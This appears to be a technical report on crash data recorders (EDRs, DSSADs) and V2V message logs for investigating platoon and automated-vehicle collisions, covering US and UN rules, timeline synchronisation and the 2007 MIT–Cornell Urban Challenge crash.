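The American rule, Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations, began in 2006 with the same five seconds at two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200 readings of each item instead of ten. The change applies to speed, accelerator use and brake use, which every EDR under the rule must store, and to engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering if the EDR stores them.

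NHTSA based the change on a Virginia Tech study. The researchers first looked at real crashes and found that five seconds of data missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes and 88 per cent of road departures. They then used recordings of everyday driving to estimate how many seconds of data an investigator needs. For rear-end crashes, 12.3 seconds would cover 90 per cent of cases. Intersection crashes require longer recordings, so NHTSA chose 20 seconds.

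These figures describe human drivers and may fit platoons poorly. If a radio link drops and the driver of a following vehicle takes control 40 seconds before the crash, even the longer record begins too late to show the handover. The faster sampling is probably the more valuable change for cooperating vehicles. At ten readings a second, a vehicle travelling at 27 metres a second moves 2.7 metres between readings, and a half-second delay in braking spans about five readings.

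Most American cars will not have the longer record for some time. NHTSA first set a deadline of September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule published in May, replaced it with a phase-in:

| Production from 1 September | Share of a maker's EDR-equipped vehicles that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% |
| 2029 | 50% |
| 2030 | 75% |
| 2031 | 100% |

Small manufacturers have until September 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until September 2033. So two cars built in the same year may hold very different amounts of data, and the investigator can't tell from the year alone how much a car holds.

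Part 563 applies only to light vehicles with frontal airbags, and only if the manufacturer chooses to install an EDR. NHTSA estimated that 99.5 per cent of model year 2021 vehicles up to 3,855 kg had a recorder that met the rule. The rule does not cover heavy trucks, so it excludes platooning freight trucks such as the pair in Ohio.

### Heavy trucks and the last stop

A car's EDR trigger would not work on a loaded truck. Suppose a 40-tonne truck runs into a stationary 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h and pushes it along. The car's speed rises by 48 km/h, but the truck's falls by less than 2 km/h. If the truck's EDR needed a change of 8 km/h to trigger, it would not record a collision that could kill the people in the car.

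UN Regulation 169, in force since June 2024 according to the United Nations, therefore uses other triggers for buses and for goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes, including sudden deceleration, the activation of a safety system and the vehicle's last stop. A driver who has hit something will usually pull over, so the data from just before the last stop should cover the collision. The European Commission's delegated regulation of 26 July 2024 applies the same requirements for data capture, time zero, overwriting and power failure to heavy vehicles in the EU.

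OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), from the international carmakers' association and the European suppliers' association, calls all three of these triggers unreliable signs of a crash, because a truck stops many times a day and brakes hard without hitting anything. The associations worried most about the new rules for automated driving, under which an EDR trigger can also start a much larger recording. They considered sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger for data that a vehicle must store for several months. They would prefer to rely on airbag systems, where trucks have them, or on a new independent trigger alongside collision detection.

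This objection comes from companies that would bear the cost, but the US government shared part of it. UNECE's *Proposal for new regulation for Approval of Event Data Recorders* reports that the American delegate complained of "technical deficiencies with the last stop trigger" and warned of limited experience with recorders in heavy vehicles.

GlobalAutoRegs explains that each saved stop wears the memory slightly, which is a problem for vehicles that often stand still for more than 20 seconds. To reduce this wear, UNECE's *UN R169* (2026), an amendment that a UN working party approved with changes, lets the EDR keep some last-stop data in temporary memory. The recorder moves the data to permanent memory when another trigger occurs or someone turns off the vehicle's master switch. Temporary memory is erased when power is lost, so a rescuer who disconnects the battery before turning off the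 master switch could destroy the record.

Driving on after a crash could also destroy the data. *UN R169* (2026), a September 2026 proposal from the European Commission and Germany, would have the temporary memory hold records of at least five stops and replace the oldest first. If a memory held only five, a truck driver who did not notice a minor collision might erase the relevant data within the hour by stopping at a few traffic lights. An investigator who learns of such a collision should contact the haulier the same day.

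### Recorders for automated driving

An EDR shows how a vehicle moved, while a DSSAD is meant to show who or what was driving it. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, compare the DSSAD to an aircraft's black box. The DSSAD writes a time-stamped entry whenever the automated system takes or gives up control, prompts a human to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a severe fault. A collision also triggers a more detailed recording.

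In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation 185 on automated driving, together with a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, for countries with other approval systems. Regulation 185 covers heavy trucks as well as cars, as the listing on GlobalAutoRegs shows. Annex 8 contains the recording requirements. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* describes the main groups of data, and UNECE's *ADS* (2026) adds the images:

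| Data | When the DSSAD records them | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Activation and deactivation | Each time, with a time stamp | Shows whether software or a human was driving |
| Exit from the system's permitted conditions | Each time, with a time stamp | Shows whether the system was operating where it should not have been |
| Fallback responses | Each time, with a time stamp | Shows when the system gave up normal driving |
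| Vehicle dynamics | Around a trigger such as a collision | Shows how the vehicle moved |
| Sensor information | Around a trigger | Helps show what the system could detect |
| Visual images | From 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after | Shows the road, other vehicles and later impacts |

The images may settle many disputes that an EDR cannot. A vehicle travelling at 27 metres a second covers 189 metres in the seven seconds before a crash, enough to show a motorcycle cutting into a gap or a leader swerving around debris. The seven seconds afterwards matter when a light first contact leads to a worse one. Sensor information can help with the question about Molly. In February 2026 the UN working group agreed definitions for "detected objects", according to UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). At that meeting the group had not yet agreed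 whether the storage should resist fire, which is a concern after a truck crash.

Seven seconds of images can be too short to capture a bad handover to the driver. The UK Department for Transport's paper *Driving mode transition information relative to collision investigation* (2026) describes a crash in which the first alert to the driver lasted 5 seconds and the second 8 seconds, before a third told the driver to hold the wheel. The images would miss the beginning of such a sequence. The time-stamped entries are not limited to seven seconds, so an investigator should read them first and use the images for the final seconds.

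Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the US would have to go through its own rule-making before the global version applied there. Automated vehicles already on American roads therefore face no federal DSSAD requirement, though their operators may record much more than any rule demands.

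### Choosing what a DSSAD should store

Chen and Hynd work at TRL, the research company involved in the HelmUK platooning trial. The British government paid them to advise on what a DSSAD should contain, and the results became part of the UK's contribution to the UN negotiations. They began with the data available inside an automated vehicle and asked collision investigators which items were essential and which were only desirable. They then drafted a specification for each priority item, checked it against existing standards and tested the list on imagined incidents.

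Testing the list on incidents is a sensible method because the designers must say which question each item would answer. Chen and Hynd's categories include the vehicle's movements, the operator's status and control inputs, the operating environment and the health of the system. They also wanted the data to show any difference between what the ADS should have done and what it did. But the list had to keep the recording burden low for manufacturers, so it was bound to omit something.

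A record of what the system did may not explain why it did it. TRL's investigators say on the company's expert-witness site that DSSAD data will not help with some relevant questions, such as whether the vehicle should have avoided the collision and why it did not. Images and detected objects may show that a following truck's system had the lead vehicle in view, but they do not show which other manoeuvres its planning software considered or why it rejected them. To find that out, the investigator needs the manufacturer's internal logs or a chance to rerun the same software.

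The DSSAD's main purposes are to monitor the safety of automated driving and to identify when the system was in control. The UN negotiators agreed that people could also use the data to settle liability but that this was not the primary goal, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This helps to explain why the data groups fit a single vehicle better than a dispute between two vehicles.

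### Do the rules require vehicles to store V2V messages?

No rule in force for vehicles on sale appears to require it. The main texts compare as follows:

| Text | Legal force | V2V messages |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 160 | Binding for cars and vans where countries apply it | No entry in the list of data |
| US Part 563 | Binding for light vehicles that have an EDR | None among the timed pre-crash items |
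| UN Regulation 185 | In force from January 2027 at the earliest | The guidance names sensor information but not messages |
| IEEE 1616.1 | Voluntary | NHTSA describes it as covering time-stamped flags for human or machine control |
| SAE J3197 | Voluntary | Cannot oblige a manufacturer to keep them |
| PAS 1882 | A specification for trials | Covers information that the system receives |

IEEE 1616.1 is a standard for DSSADs from the engineering association IEEE, and SAE J3197 is a recommended practice for data loggers in automated driving systems. A regulator could make either compulsory, but NHTSA declined in May 2026 to adopt the IEEE standard, for procedural reasons. The proposal it was considering concerned only the timetable for EDRs, and the law behind that proposal did not address automated driving.

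The closest match is the British specification PAS 1882, presented in BSI's *Data collection and management for automated vehicle trials* (2021). It covers trials of cooperative automated vehicles on any land that the public can enter. Its scope includes information that the system or the trial's organiser receives, even if the system does not use it for driving. A V2V message fits that description well. But PAS 1882 is for trials, so it would not help after a crash between two trucks in ordinary commercial service.

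China may be stricter. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), its delegate told the UN working party that the national regulation builds on the draft global text with additional and more detailed provisions. It is unclear whether those provisions cover messages from other vehicles. That question will become urgent in China first if the country makes radios compulsory in new commercial trucks, as its draft standard proposes.

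When the EU wrote its rules for automated vehicles, it postponed setting a common format for exchanging data between trucks of different makes in a platoon. Standardisation work was still going on, according to a recital on EUR-Lex. Without a common format, two hauliers may hold message logs that need different software to read.

An investigator should ask directly for the messages the vehicles exchanged instead of expecting them in a crash download. The supplier of the platooning software may have logged them for its own development. A roadside unit or another car in range may also have stored a copy. If nobody kept the messages, the investigator may find that the follower braked late but be unable to tell whether the leader's message was false, late or misread, and a different company may be responsible for each of those failures.

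### Who may read the records

UN Regulation 160 leaves data retrieval to national law. In the US, the manufacturer must make a download tool commercially available, and the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs an exception under the Act, such as a court order or the one for traffic-safety research that does not disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle identification number. After a crash between two hauliers' vehicles, each haulier controls the data from its own vehicle and may have reasons to withhold it.

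TRL's *The hidden truth* (2024) reports that British investigators' access to vehicle data had improved by 2024 after changes in regulation, although they still had some compatibility problems. It also lists other sources, including tachographs, fleet-tracking systems, dashcams and infotainment systems. These are worth collecting even when the EDR is intact, because a fleet-tracking record may supply the date and location that the EDR lacks.

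UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows a DSSAD to store its data on or off the vehicle, provided that an authorised person can retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard. Parking the damaged truck does not protect records on a company's server, so the investigator should also send the company a written request to preserve them. The guidance also requires the vehicle's own display to show when the automated system was switched on or off, with limits on who can see the exact times.

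An IEEE group warned NHTSA that outsiders could use a car's diagnostic port to read or delete crash data. It wanted encrypted keys that would lock the data against everyone except the owner and people with a legal exception. Locking the data would make the evidence more trustworthy in a dispute between companies, since any of them might gain from a missing record. But an owner who holds the key could still refuse to use it.

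### Cost, privacy and the case for more data

Manufacturers object to longer recordings mostly because of the redesign involved. The vehicle's battery may fail in a crash, so the EDR uses a small reserve of electricity in capacitors to move its data into permanent memory. Moving twenty seconds of data takes longer than moving five, and suppliers told NHTSA that the longer recordings may require larger capacitors, new circuit boards and perhaps new crash tests. They also said they finish software 18 months before production begins.

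The cost per vehicle is small. NHTSA estimated it at $0.87 for a software update to $2.20 for a full hardware upgrade. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, argued that the change needed little more than software and some extra memory, and that delay would hold back safety research. NHTSA still granted the delay. Part 563 does not require vehicles to have an EDR, and the carmakers' association had warned that some companies might disable theirs if they could not redesign them in time. That threat was a stronger argument for delay than the cost, but it would no longer apply if the US made recorders compulsory.

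Vehicles will probably have enough memory to store V2V messages. If a signed message takes up 400 bytes and a partner vehicle sends ten a second, 20 seconds of its messages take up 80 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. A DSSAD under Regulation 185 will already have to store 14 seconds of images. Agreeing on a format, and on how to record when each message arrived and what the software did with it, would probably cost more than the storage.

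An anonymous commenter raised a privacy objection, telling NHTSA that data on speed, braking and seat-belt use could harm owners if others misused them, and asked for clear limits on access. NHTSA replied that Part 563 does not require personally identifiable data, that the EDR keeps overwriting its buffer unless a crash occurs, and that the owner controls the record. This answer is reasonable for an EDR, but it works less well for a DSSAD, whose images can show pedestrians who never agreed to be recorded, or for a message log, which would contain the positions of other people's vehicles.

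A log that saved messages only around a crash, and only from vehicles whose messages the software had used, would answer much of that objection. It would also give investigators most of what they need to tell a false message from a late one, but they would still lack the earlier history. Manufacturers have accepted that some kinds of data should go back further. In June 2026, OICA and CLEPA proposed keeping drowsiness and attention warnings for the 600 seconds before a collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These warnings are short entries that take little space, and a note that a radio link had dropped would be just as short.

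The UN working group has left near misses to a second phase of its work on the DSSAD, and its members still need to agree on what counts as one. The definition matters for platoons, where a link might drop six times in the week before a crash, with the driver recovering each time. Those events could show that the haulier or the software supplier had reason to act, but a recorder triggered only by a collision would store none of them.

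## Putting two vehicles' records on one timeline

An investigator who wants to know which vehicle braked first has to put both vehicles' records on one clock. Each crash recorder counts from its own time zero and does not have to store the time of day, so the investigator needs to align the records on an event that appears in both, such as the impact or a message that one vehicle sent and the other received. The investigator can then use video, road marks and physics to check whether the resulting timeline is possible.

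### What a tenth of a second is worth

A clock error puts a vehicle in the wrong place, and the faster the vehicle, the larger the mistake. At 22 metres a second, or about 80 km/h, an error of 100 milliseconds gives:

position error = speed × clock error = 22 × 0.1 = 2.2 metres

That is about half the length of a car, and about a seventh of a 15-metre platooning gap.

Clock errors distort the order of events more easily than the vehicles' positions. Suppose a platoon leader starts to brake at 10.00 seconds and the follower responds at 10.06. If the follower's clock is 100 milliseconds behind, its log gives 9.96, and the follower appears to have braked before the leader. Its prompt response to a message then looks like a reaction to something else, perhaps an obstacle that was not there.

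An investigator can be sure which of two events came first only if the gap between them is larger than the possible clock error. This seldom causes trouble with human drivers, because they usually take a second or more to react. Software that brakes in response to a message may react within a tenth of a second.

### Matching the impact

A collision pushes on both vehicles at the same instant, so the impact is the easiest event to match. Each record has 100 readings of the change in speed per second, and the investigator can slide one record along the other until both curves start to rise at the same point. This should align them to within a few hundredths of a second. Setting the two time zeros equal would be less reliable.

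The same curves help to show that both records belong to the same crash. The vehicles push on each other with equal force, so the lighter one changes speed more:

A's change in speed ÷ B's change in speed = B's mass ÷ A's mass

The expected ratio is approximate because the tyres also grip the road. But if two recordings are far from it, one of them is wrong or they come from different crashes.

Truck records are harder to align. Hard braking or a stop can trigger a truck's recorder, so the record may not be centred on the collision (*A Statistical Analysis of Data from Heavy Vehicle Event Data Recorders*, 2009). Colorado State University's *Using RPM to Synchronize DDEC Reports to J1939* also cites tests of one make of engine recorder in which some brake and clutch entries came more than a second late. A truck moving at 22 metres a second travels more than 22 metres in that time, so an investigator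 who trusts the brake entry might blame a following truck for a delay that existed only in its recorder. The university's project set out to align the recorder's reports with data from the truck's internal network by matching engine speed, which both contain.

Ray, Swanson and Starr (2023), in *Methodology for Reconciliation of Different Forms of Electronic Data*, work through a real case near Miami. An SUV was crossing a six-lane boulevard when a sedan on the boulevard hit it, killing someone in the sedan. Both vehicles had entered the junction on a green light, the signals had worked properly, and neither recorder had stamped its data with the time. The engineers confirmed where the impact happened and worked backwards. Adding up the recorded speeds gives each vehicle's approximate distance from the point of impact:

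| Time before impact | SUV | Sedan |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 seconds | 16 m away, 2 km/h | 70 m away, 63 km/h |
| 3.3 seconds | 16 m away, 2 km/h | 53 m away, 59 km/h |
| 2.3 seconds | 14 m away, 10 km/h | 37 m away, 57 km/h |
| 1.3 seconds | 10 m away, 20 km/h | 21 m away, 58 km/h |
| 0.3 seconds | 3 m away, 32 km/h | 5 m away, 60 km/h |

The SUV had stopped inside the junction to let a turning vehicle pass and was still there when the sedan's light turned green, which neither recorder alone could have shown. The SUV's driver pulled away when the sedan was about 50 metres off. The sedan's driver had been slowing down but pressed the accelerator again about 2.5 seconds before the impact.

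The traffic light changes were the hardest events to place on the timeline. A security camera had filmed part of the crash but not the signals, and the junction kept no detailed log of them. Ray and colleagues estimated the changes from the programmed signal timings and from when other traffic in the video moved, since drivers tend to set off shortly after a light turns green.

### Using satellite time and messages

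V2V messages contain a time stamp from the sender's satellite receiver, and two vehicles with good reception should agree to within a millisecond. Bauder, Festag and colleagues (2024), in *Data accuracy in Vehicle-to-X cooperative awareness messages*, describe how to use it. The European stamp counts milliseconds from the start of 2004, but the message has room only for the remainder after dividing by 65,536. The count therefore starts again about every 66 seconds, and the investigator needs another source for the approximate time. The delay of a message is then:

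delay = time received − time generated

If the count has restarted in between, the answer is negative and the investigator adds 65,536. A message generated at 65,500 and received at 40 took 76 milliseconds. (The formula that Bauder and colleagues print for this case has two signs swapped and would give 131 seconds.)

The calculated delay is accurate only if the receiver also uses satellite time. In the tests, the receiving computer took its time from the internet, so the calculated delay included any difference between the two clocks. The investigator should also check which time standard each log follows, because GPS time is 18 seconds ahead of UTC, the civil standard.

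If one of the clocks is unreliable, messages in both directions can reveal by how much. Suppose truck A stamps a message at 10.000 seconds and truck B logs its arrival at 10.110, an apparent delay of 110 milliseconds. B then stamps a message at 10.200, and A logs its arrival at 10.130, an apparent delay of minus 70 milliseconds. A message cannot arrive before its sender transmits it, so the clocks must disagree. If both messages took equally long:

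clock difference = (110 − (−70)) ÷ 2 = 90 milliseconds

Suppose the two vehicles' logs show a message from A reaching B 110 milliseconds after it was sent, and a message from B reaching A 70 milliseconds before it was sent. If both messages took equally long, each took 20 milliseconds and B's clock is 90 milliseconds ahead of A's. Even if one was slower, neither delay can be less than zero, so B's clock must be between 70 and 110 milliseconds ahead. Further pairs of messages can narrow that range. They should come from shortly before the crash, because clocks drift.

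### Not sent or not received

A gap in the follower's message log may mean that the leader's radio didn't send a message, that the message was lost in transit, or that the follower's software discarded it.

The investigator can start by working out whether a message was due. Under the European rules, a car at 22 metres a second should transmit every 0.2 seconds, so a one-second gap means about five messages are missing. For a stationary car, a one-second gap is normal.

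A single odd interval between messages proves little. In Bauder and colleagues' recordings around Ingolstadt, many messages went out slightly before the car had met any of the official thresholds for sending one. The standard also requires cars to send less often when the radio channel is crowded. Few other connected cars were nearby during the Ingolstadt drives, so the recordings do not show how large this effect becomes in heavy traffic.

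*Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026) simulates radio traffic using the recorded movements of more than 100,000 vehicles. It measures the gap between messages that a car generates separately from the gap between messages that others receive, along with the share delivered and how busy the channel is. An investigator needs the same separation:

| Sender's log | Receiver's log | Likely explanation |
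|---|---|---|
| No message, none due | Nothing | Normal operation |
| No message, though one was due | Nothing | Fault in the sender, or a crowded channel |
| Message sent | Nothing, but another receiver has it | Blocked signal or fault in the receiver |
| Message sent | Nothing, and nobody else nearby has it | Faulty transmitter or radio interference |
| Message sent | Message received, no reaction | Fault in the receiving software, or a deliberate rejection |

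Other receivers are valuable because they have no stake in the dispute, and they can pick up many messages. *V2AIX* (2024) used roadside stations and measurement vehicles to collect more than 285,000 messages from over 2,380 vehicles and roadside units on public roads. The purpose was to build a research dataset, though, and an ordinary car in range may discard the messages it receives.

Whether a message should have arrived also depends on how far apart the vehicles were. Bauder, Kubjatko and colleagues (2022), in *Does Vehicle-2-X Radio Transmission Technology Need to Be Considered within Accident Analysis*, calculated the distance between vehicles five seconds before various types of crash and compared it with the range of the two main radio technologies. Investigators can do the same for a real crash. Two trucks 15 metres apart ought to be in contact, but two cars approaching a corner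 from behind buildings may not be.

Privacy measures can create a false gap in a car's record. Cars change the identity they broadcast so that nobody can follow them for long, and the Volkswagens around Ingolstadt did so after 17 to 29 minutes. In a log, one car seems to stop transmitting and another to appear in the same place. The investigator can join the two records if position and speed continue smoothly from one to the other.

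### Showing who sent a message

The sender's software signs each V2V message with a secret key, so a valid signature shows that the message came from the holder of that key and has not changed since. The accompanying certificate contains a pseudonym instead of a name. *A Blockchain Based Liability Attribution Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Oham, Kanhere and colleagues, 2018) reports that in one pilot a certificate lasted about five minutes. Under the paper's proposal, the transport authority and the police or courts must cooperate to identify the vehicle. An investigator would have to ask both, and would need the certificate as well as the message.

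Signatures protect some parts of a log much better than others. If the follower's owner wanted to blame the leader, it could not forge a message from the leader without stealing the leader's key, but it could delete a genuine one. It could also change the recorded arrival time, because the receiver writes that and the sender's signature does not cover it. The follower's log is therefore good evidence of what a message contained but much weaker evidence that it came late.

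Oham and colleagues propose to prevent tampering by putting crash data, software updates and maintenance reports on a blockchain that manufacturers, insurers and authorities share. Each block of records includes a code calculated from the block before it, so anyone who alters an old record must also alter every later block. This makes later changes easy to detect. The blockchain doesn't protect against records that were false when entered, and the proposal assumes that the vehicle has tamper-resistant storage. A company could get much of the benefit more cheaply by calculating a code from its own log and sending it to an insurer straight after the crash.

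### Checking against video, marks and physics

Two records can agree and still be wrong, so Ray and colleagues advise against using recorder data until physical evidence has confirmed it. Scrapes on the road can fix the point of impact, and the vehicles' masses and resting positions limit how fast they could have been going. Skid marks are becoming rarer because anti-lock brakes leave few.

Video is often the best check. *New developments on EDR (Event Data Recorder) for automated vehicles* (Böhm, Kubjatko and colleagues, 2020) describes a collision between a car and a motorcycle in a 30 km/h zone. Neither vehicle had an EDR that outsiders could read, and neither had left marks before the collision. The distance the rider was thrown suggested speeding, but such calculations can be off by 10 km/h in either direction. Video from the car's own cameras, obtained through a prosecutor's order,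 confirmed the speeding and showed that a third vehicle had blocked the car driver's view, which a speed record could not have shown.

To get positions from a video, engineers scan the scene with a laser, build a three-dimensional model and work out where the camera was in it. They then place model vehicles to match each frame. At 30 frames a second, a vehicle travelling at 22 metres a second moves about 0.7 metres between frames, so a good video can be more precise than a recorder that takes two readings a second. The camera near Miami had too poor an angle to measure speeds well.

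Aligning video with vehicle data is slow. Richardson and Sanborn automated it by comparing the apparent motion in dashcam video with data from the car's internal network. Their software matched 22 per cent of a 125-hour collection and made no false matches. The method is useful for sorting large archives, but for most crashes somebody will still have to align the records by hand.

### How accurate V2V data are

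The most direct test of V2V data for reconstruction comes from Bauder and colleagues. They drove three Volkswagen models on a test site and a motorway, and compared the position, speed and heading in each car's messages with a reference system accurate to about a centimetre. These are the typical errors, averaged over the three cars:

| | Constant speed | Full acceleration | Full braking | Curves |
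|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.3 km/h | 3.0 km/h | 8.9 km/h | 0.3 km/h |
| Position along the road | 2.0 m | 2.5 m | 2.4 m | 0.5 m |
| Position across the road | 0.3 m | 0.8 m | 1.1 m | 1.1 m |
| Heading | 0.1° | 0.1° | less than 0.1° | 1.9° |

For comparison, experienced analysts are supposed to estimate a collision speed from the damage to within 5 km/h, and a Korean study that checked reconstructed speeds against recorders found an average error of 9 km/h. Speeds from the messages are much more accurate than both at a steady speed, but they lose that advantage under full braking, when a platoon investigator most needs them. The error under full braking also differed widely between models: it was 4.2 km/h for the newest car, the ID.4, and 17.1 km/h for the oldest, the Golf.

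The pattern of errors suggests that some of the data were already old when the car sent them. The error in position along the road grew with speed, and the error in speed grew with acceleration, as they would if the values were a fraction of a second out of date. At 22 metres a second, a 2-metre error corresponds to a lag of about 90 milliseconds. Bauder and colleagues attribute the position errors to the limits of ordinary satellite positioning and conclude that the clocks agreed well. The clocks could have agreed even if the data were old, if the car stamped each message with the correct time but filled it with slightly older measurements. An investigator would then need to correct for the lag, which may differ between car models.

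All three cars came from one manufacturer, and the weather was clear and dry, with good satellite reception. Errors on a city street could be much larger. The researchers have since tried to reduce the position error after the event in *Post-Processing Kalman Filter Application for Improving Cooperative Awareness Messages' Position Data Accuracy*, using a filter that combines successive measurements with a model of how vehicles move. Even imperfect positions are useful, because EDRs under the UN rule store none.

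EDR speeds can also be wrong. Böhm and colleagues note that the speed in an American EDR can be 10 per cent off when anti-lock brakes are working at full force. *A Compendium of Passenger Vehicle Event Data Recorder Literature* finds that recorded speeds tend to be too low, mainly because the wheels slip. A V2V message that gives the same speed may not confirm the EDR's figure. Bauder and colleagues think that the EDR and the message probably take their speed from the same internal network, in which case they would share the error.

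Automated reconstruction has so far developed without V2V data. *TRACER* (2026) tests a method on 1,000 American crashes, using police-style reports, scene measurements, maps and EDR data, and measures how far the reconstructed vehicle positions are from the reference positions. The software also uses another 5,217 past cases as examples. No comparable collection exists for crashes between vehicles that were exchanging messages, because there have been so few such crashes.

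### Talos and Skynet

The best-documented crash between two automated vehicles happened on 3 November 2007 in the Urban Challenge, a race held by the US defence research agency DARPA on a former air force base in Victorville, California. Eleven driverless vehicles shared the streets with human-driven cars. A DARPA driver in a chase vehicle followed each driverless vehicle and could stop that vehicle by radio. About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's Land Rover (Talos) and Cornell's Chevrolet Tahoe (Skynet) collided at a junction. Both had only minor scrapes and finished the race.

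The cars in the MIT–Cornell collision exchanged no V2V messages, but the crash is still the best model for an investigation because the two teams compared their logs and published the result together. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2009) draws on each car's internal maps, planned paths and list of detected objects. A modern EDR would probably have saved nothing, because Talos was moving at only 1.5 metres a second (5.4 km/h) on impact and Skynet at about the same speed, so neither was likely to change speed by the 8 km/h that triggers a recording.

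Their clocks did not match either. In Skynet's log, the collision occurs at about 24,500 seconds, or 6.8 hours, on a clock that presumably started before the race. In Talos's data, time is measured from the impact. As with ordinary recorders, the two records can be aligned at the impact.

### What Skynet's log shows

Skynet reached the junction first and had to turn right past concrete barriers. Its software had drawn the lane as a polygon by joining DARPA's satellite waypoints with straight lines. That works on a straight road, but on this sharp turn the polygon left out part of the real lane, and the barriers filled much of the rest. Small variations in the laser readings were enough to make the software find no way through. Each time this happened, Skynet braked, and spectators saw it stutter.

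Then the software assigned some sensor readings to the wrong object, and a phantom obstacle appeared in the lane. Skynet made an emergency stop. The phantom disappeared after about two seconds, but by then the planner had marked the lane as blocked and started a recovery routine that made the car reverse. The paper gives the distance it reversed as one vehicle length in the account from inside the software, but as about three in the description of the scene.

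Skynet moved forward again, found its path blocked a second time and dropped the requirement to stay in its lane. The routine did not allow a second reversal, to prevent the car from going back and forth endlessly, so Skynet stopped and waited. Its planner found a clear path just as Talos pulled out to pass on the left, and Skynet drove forward.

Skynet's planner did not account for Talos because Talos was outside the lane polygon and clear of Skynet's intended path. Skynet's sideways-facing lasers gave only a rough position and no speed. Its forward lasers began to track Talos as a moving object one second before the collision. Skynet had no room to steer clear, with barriers on its right and Talos on its left.

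### What Talos's log shows

Talos should have queued behind Skynet's chase vehicle. But a bug in its map software had made the lane 3 metres too wide on the left, just after two lanes merged into one, so Talos treated the chase vehicle as something at the side of the road and drove round it. When Skynet reversed into the space Talos was heading for, Talos stopped. When Skynet moved forward, Talos drove up to the stop line. Its software checked for traffic from the left, found none and continued into the junction.

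Talos classified objects only as moving or static, not as cars, and counted anything slower than 3 metres a second as static. The team set this high threshold because the laser view of a wall or parked car changes as Talos drives past, which can make the object seem to move. Skynet was moving at only 1.5 metres a second, so Talos registered it as a cluster of static objects that changed shape slightly.

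Talos planned a path between Skynet on its right and the lane boundary on its left, then turned right to enter the next road at the correct angle. At that point Skynet moved into Talos's path.

About an hour and a half earlier, Talos had collided with Caroline, another team's car, which was driving slowly towards it. Fletcher and colleagues report that Talos's software had treated Caroline as stationary too.

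### The last 550 milliseconds

Lining up both logs on the impact gives this sequence:

| Time | Skynet | Talos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second before | Starts to track Talos as a moving object | Passing Skynet |
| 550 milliseconds before | | Planner has no workable path left |
| About 500 milliseconds before | Stops updating its estimate of Talos's speed and heading | |
| 400 milliseconds before | | Coasting; DARPA's pause command takes effect |
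| Impact | Has not changed speed or direction in response to Talos | Moving at 1.5 metres a second |
| 750 milliseconds after | | Stationary |

Talos was moving at about 2 metres a second when its planner could no longer find a workable path, so it had roughly a metre left. Its emergency plan was to brake as hard as possible while keeping the steering from the last workable path. That path curved to the right, so Talos kept turning towards Skynet as it slowed.

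The table also shows the limits of a joint timeline. Talos lost its path and Skynet lost track of Talos within about 50 milliseconds of each other, and the time for Skynet is only approximate, so these figures can't establish which happened first. The order hardly matters here because neither car was using the other's data. If Skynet had been sending its estimates to Talos, knowing the order could have settled whether one failure led to the other.

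### Seven contributing factors

Fletcher and colleagues list four factors in Talos and three in Skynet:

| Car | Factor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Talos | Bug that widened the lane | Talos drove round the chase vehicle |
| Talos | Could not track slow-moving objects | Skynet counted as static |
| Talos | Did not expect a stopped but active vehicle to move | Talos passed close in front of Skynet |
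| Talos | Lane limits constrained its movement too tightly | Talos cut in, with few ways to escape |
| Skynet | Assigned sensor readings to the wrong objects | A phantom obstacle led to the reversal |
| Skynet | Did not allow for a moving vehicle beside it in the junction | Skynet drove forward as Talos passed |
| Skynet | Drew the lane too narrow | Skynet stuttered and lingered in the junction |

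"The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened" describes only the widened lane as a simple bug. The other causes came from difficult compromises, including two opposite ways of deciding which noisy laser readings belonged to a real moving object. Cornell's team accepted some false obstacles, while MIT's team suppressed false movement and so missed slow vehicles. Both choices had worked for hours in traffic. The collision required both Cornell's car stopping for obstacles that were not there and MIT's car failing to detect that it had started moving again.

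The number of factors does not measure each team's share of the blame. A count of four to three could easily reverse if somebody merged two of the first team's factors and split one of the second team's.

### What would have prevented it, and who was at fault

According to the paper, Talos would have had to queue behind the chase vehicle without the extra lane width, and would have passed Skynet successfully if Skynet had stayed still. If Skynet had been moving faster than 3 metres a second, Talos would have recognised it as a moving object, blocked off the space ahead of it and given way, much as it had braked and swerved for a faster robot earlier in the race.

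These statements are plausible because the engineers knew how their own software worked. But they reasoned from the logs and do not report rerunning the whole encounter with one factor changed, which would test causation more strictly. They did try one alternative, a program that detects vehicles explicitly, on Talos's recorded data. It found Skynet and the chase vehicle in only some frames and raised false alarms, so they say only that it might have helped.

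DARPA's director, Tony Tether, said afterwards that officials had not determined which team was at fault, according to MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007). The later paper does not assign fault either, and attributes the collision to "confounding assumptions across the two vehicles", along with bugs and the layout of the road. That is a reasonable engineering conclusion, though both teams had an interest in not assigning blame. If such a crash injured someone, a court would still have to divide the responsibility, and the paper's facts would help it much more than that conclusion.

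### Would messages have helped?

Fletcher and colleagues compared messages between vehicles to the eye contact that human drivers make at close quarters. DARPA's traffic drivers missed eye contact so much that they watched the robots' front wheels for hints of where the robots would go. The engineers thought that cars could eventually tell each other their intentions and coordinate better than people do with eye contact. They also expected problems with inaccurate data, vehicles that have no radio, and attacks that block communication. They did not claim that messages would have prevented this collision.

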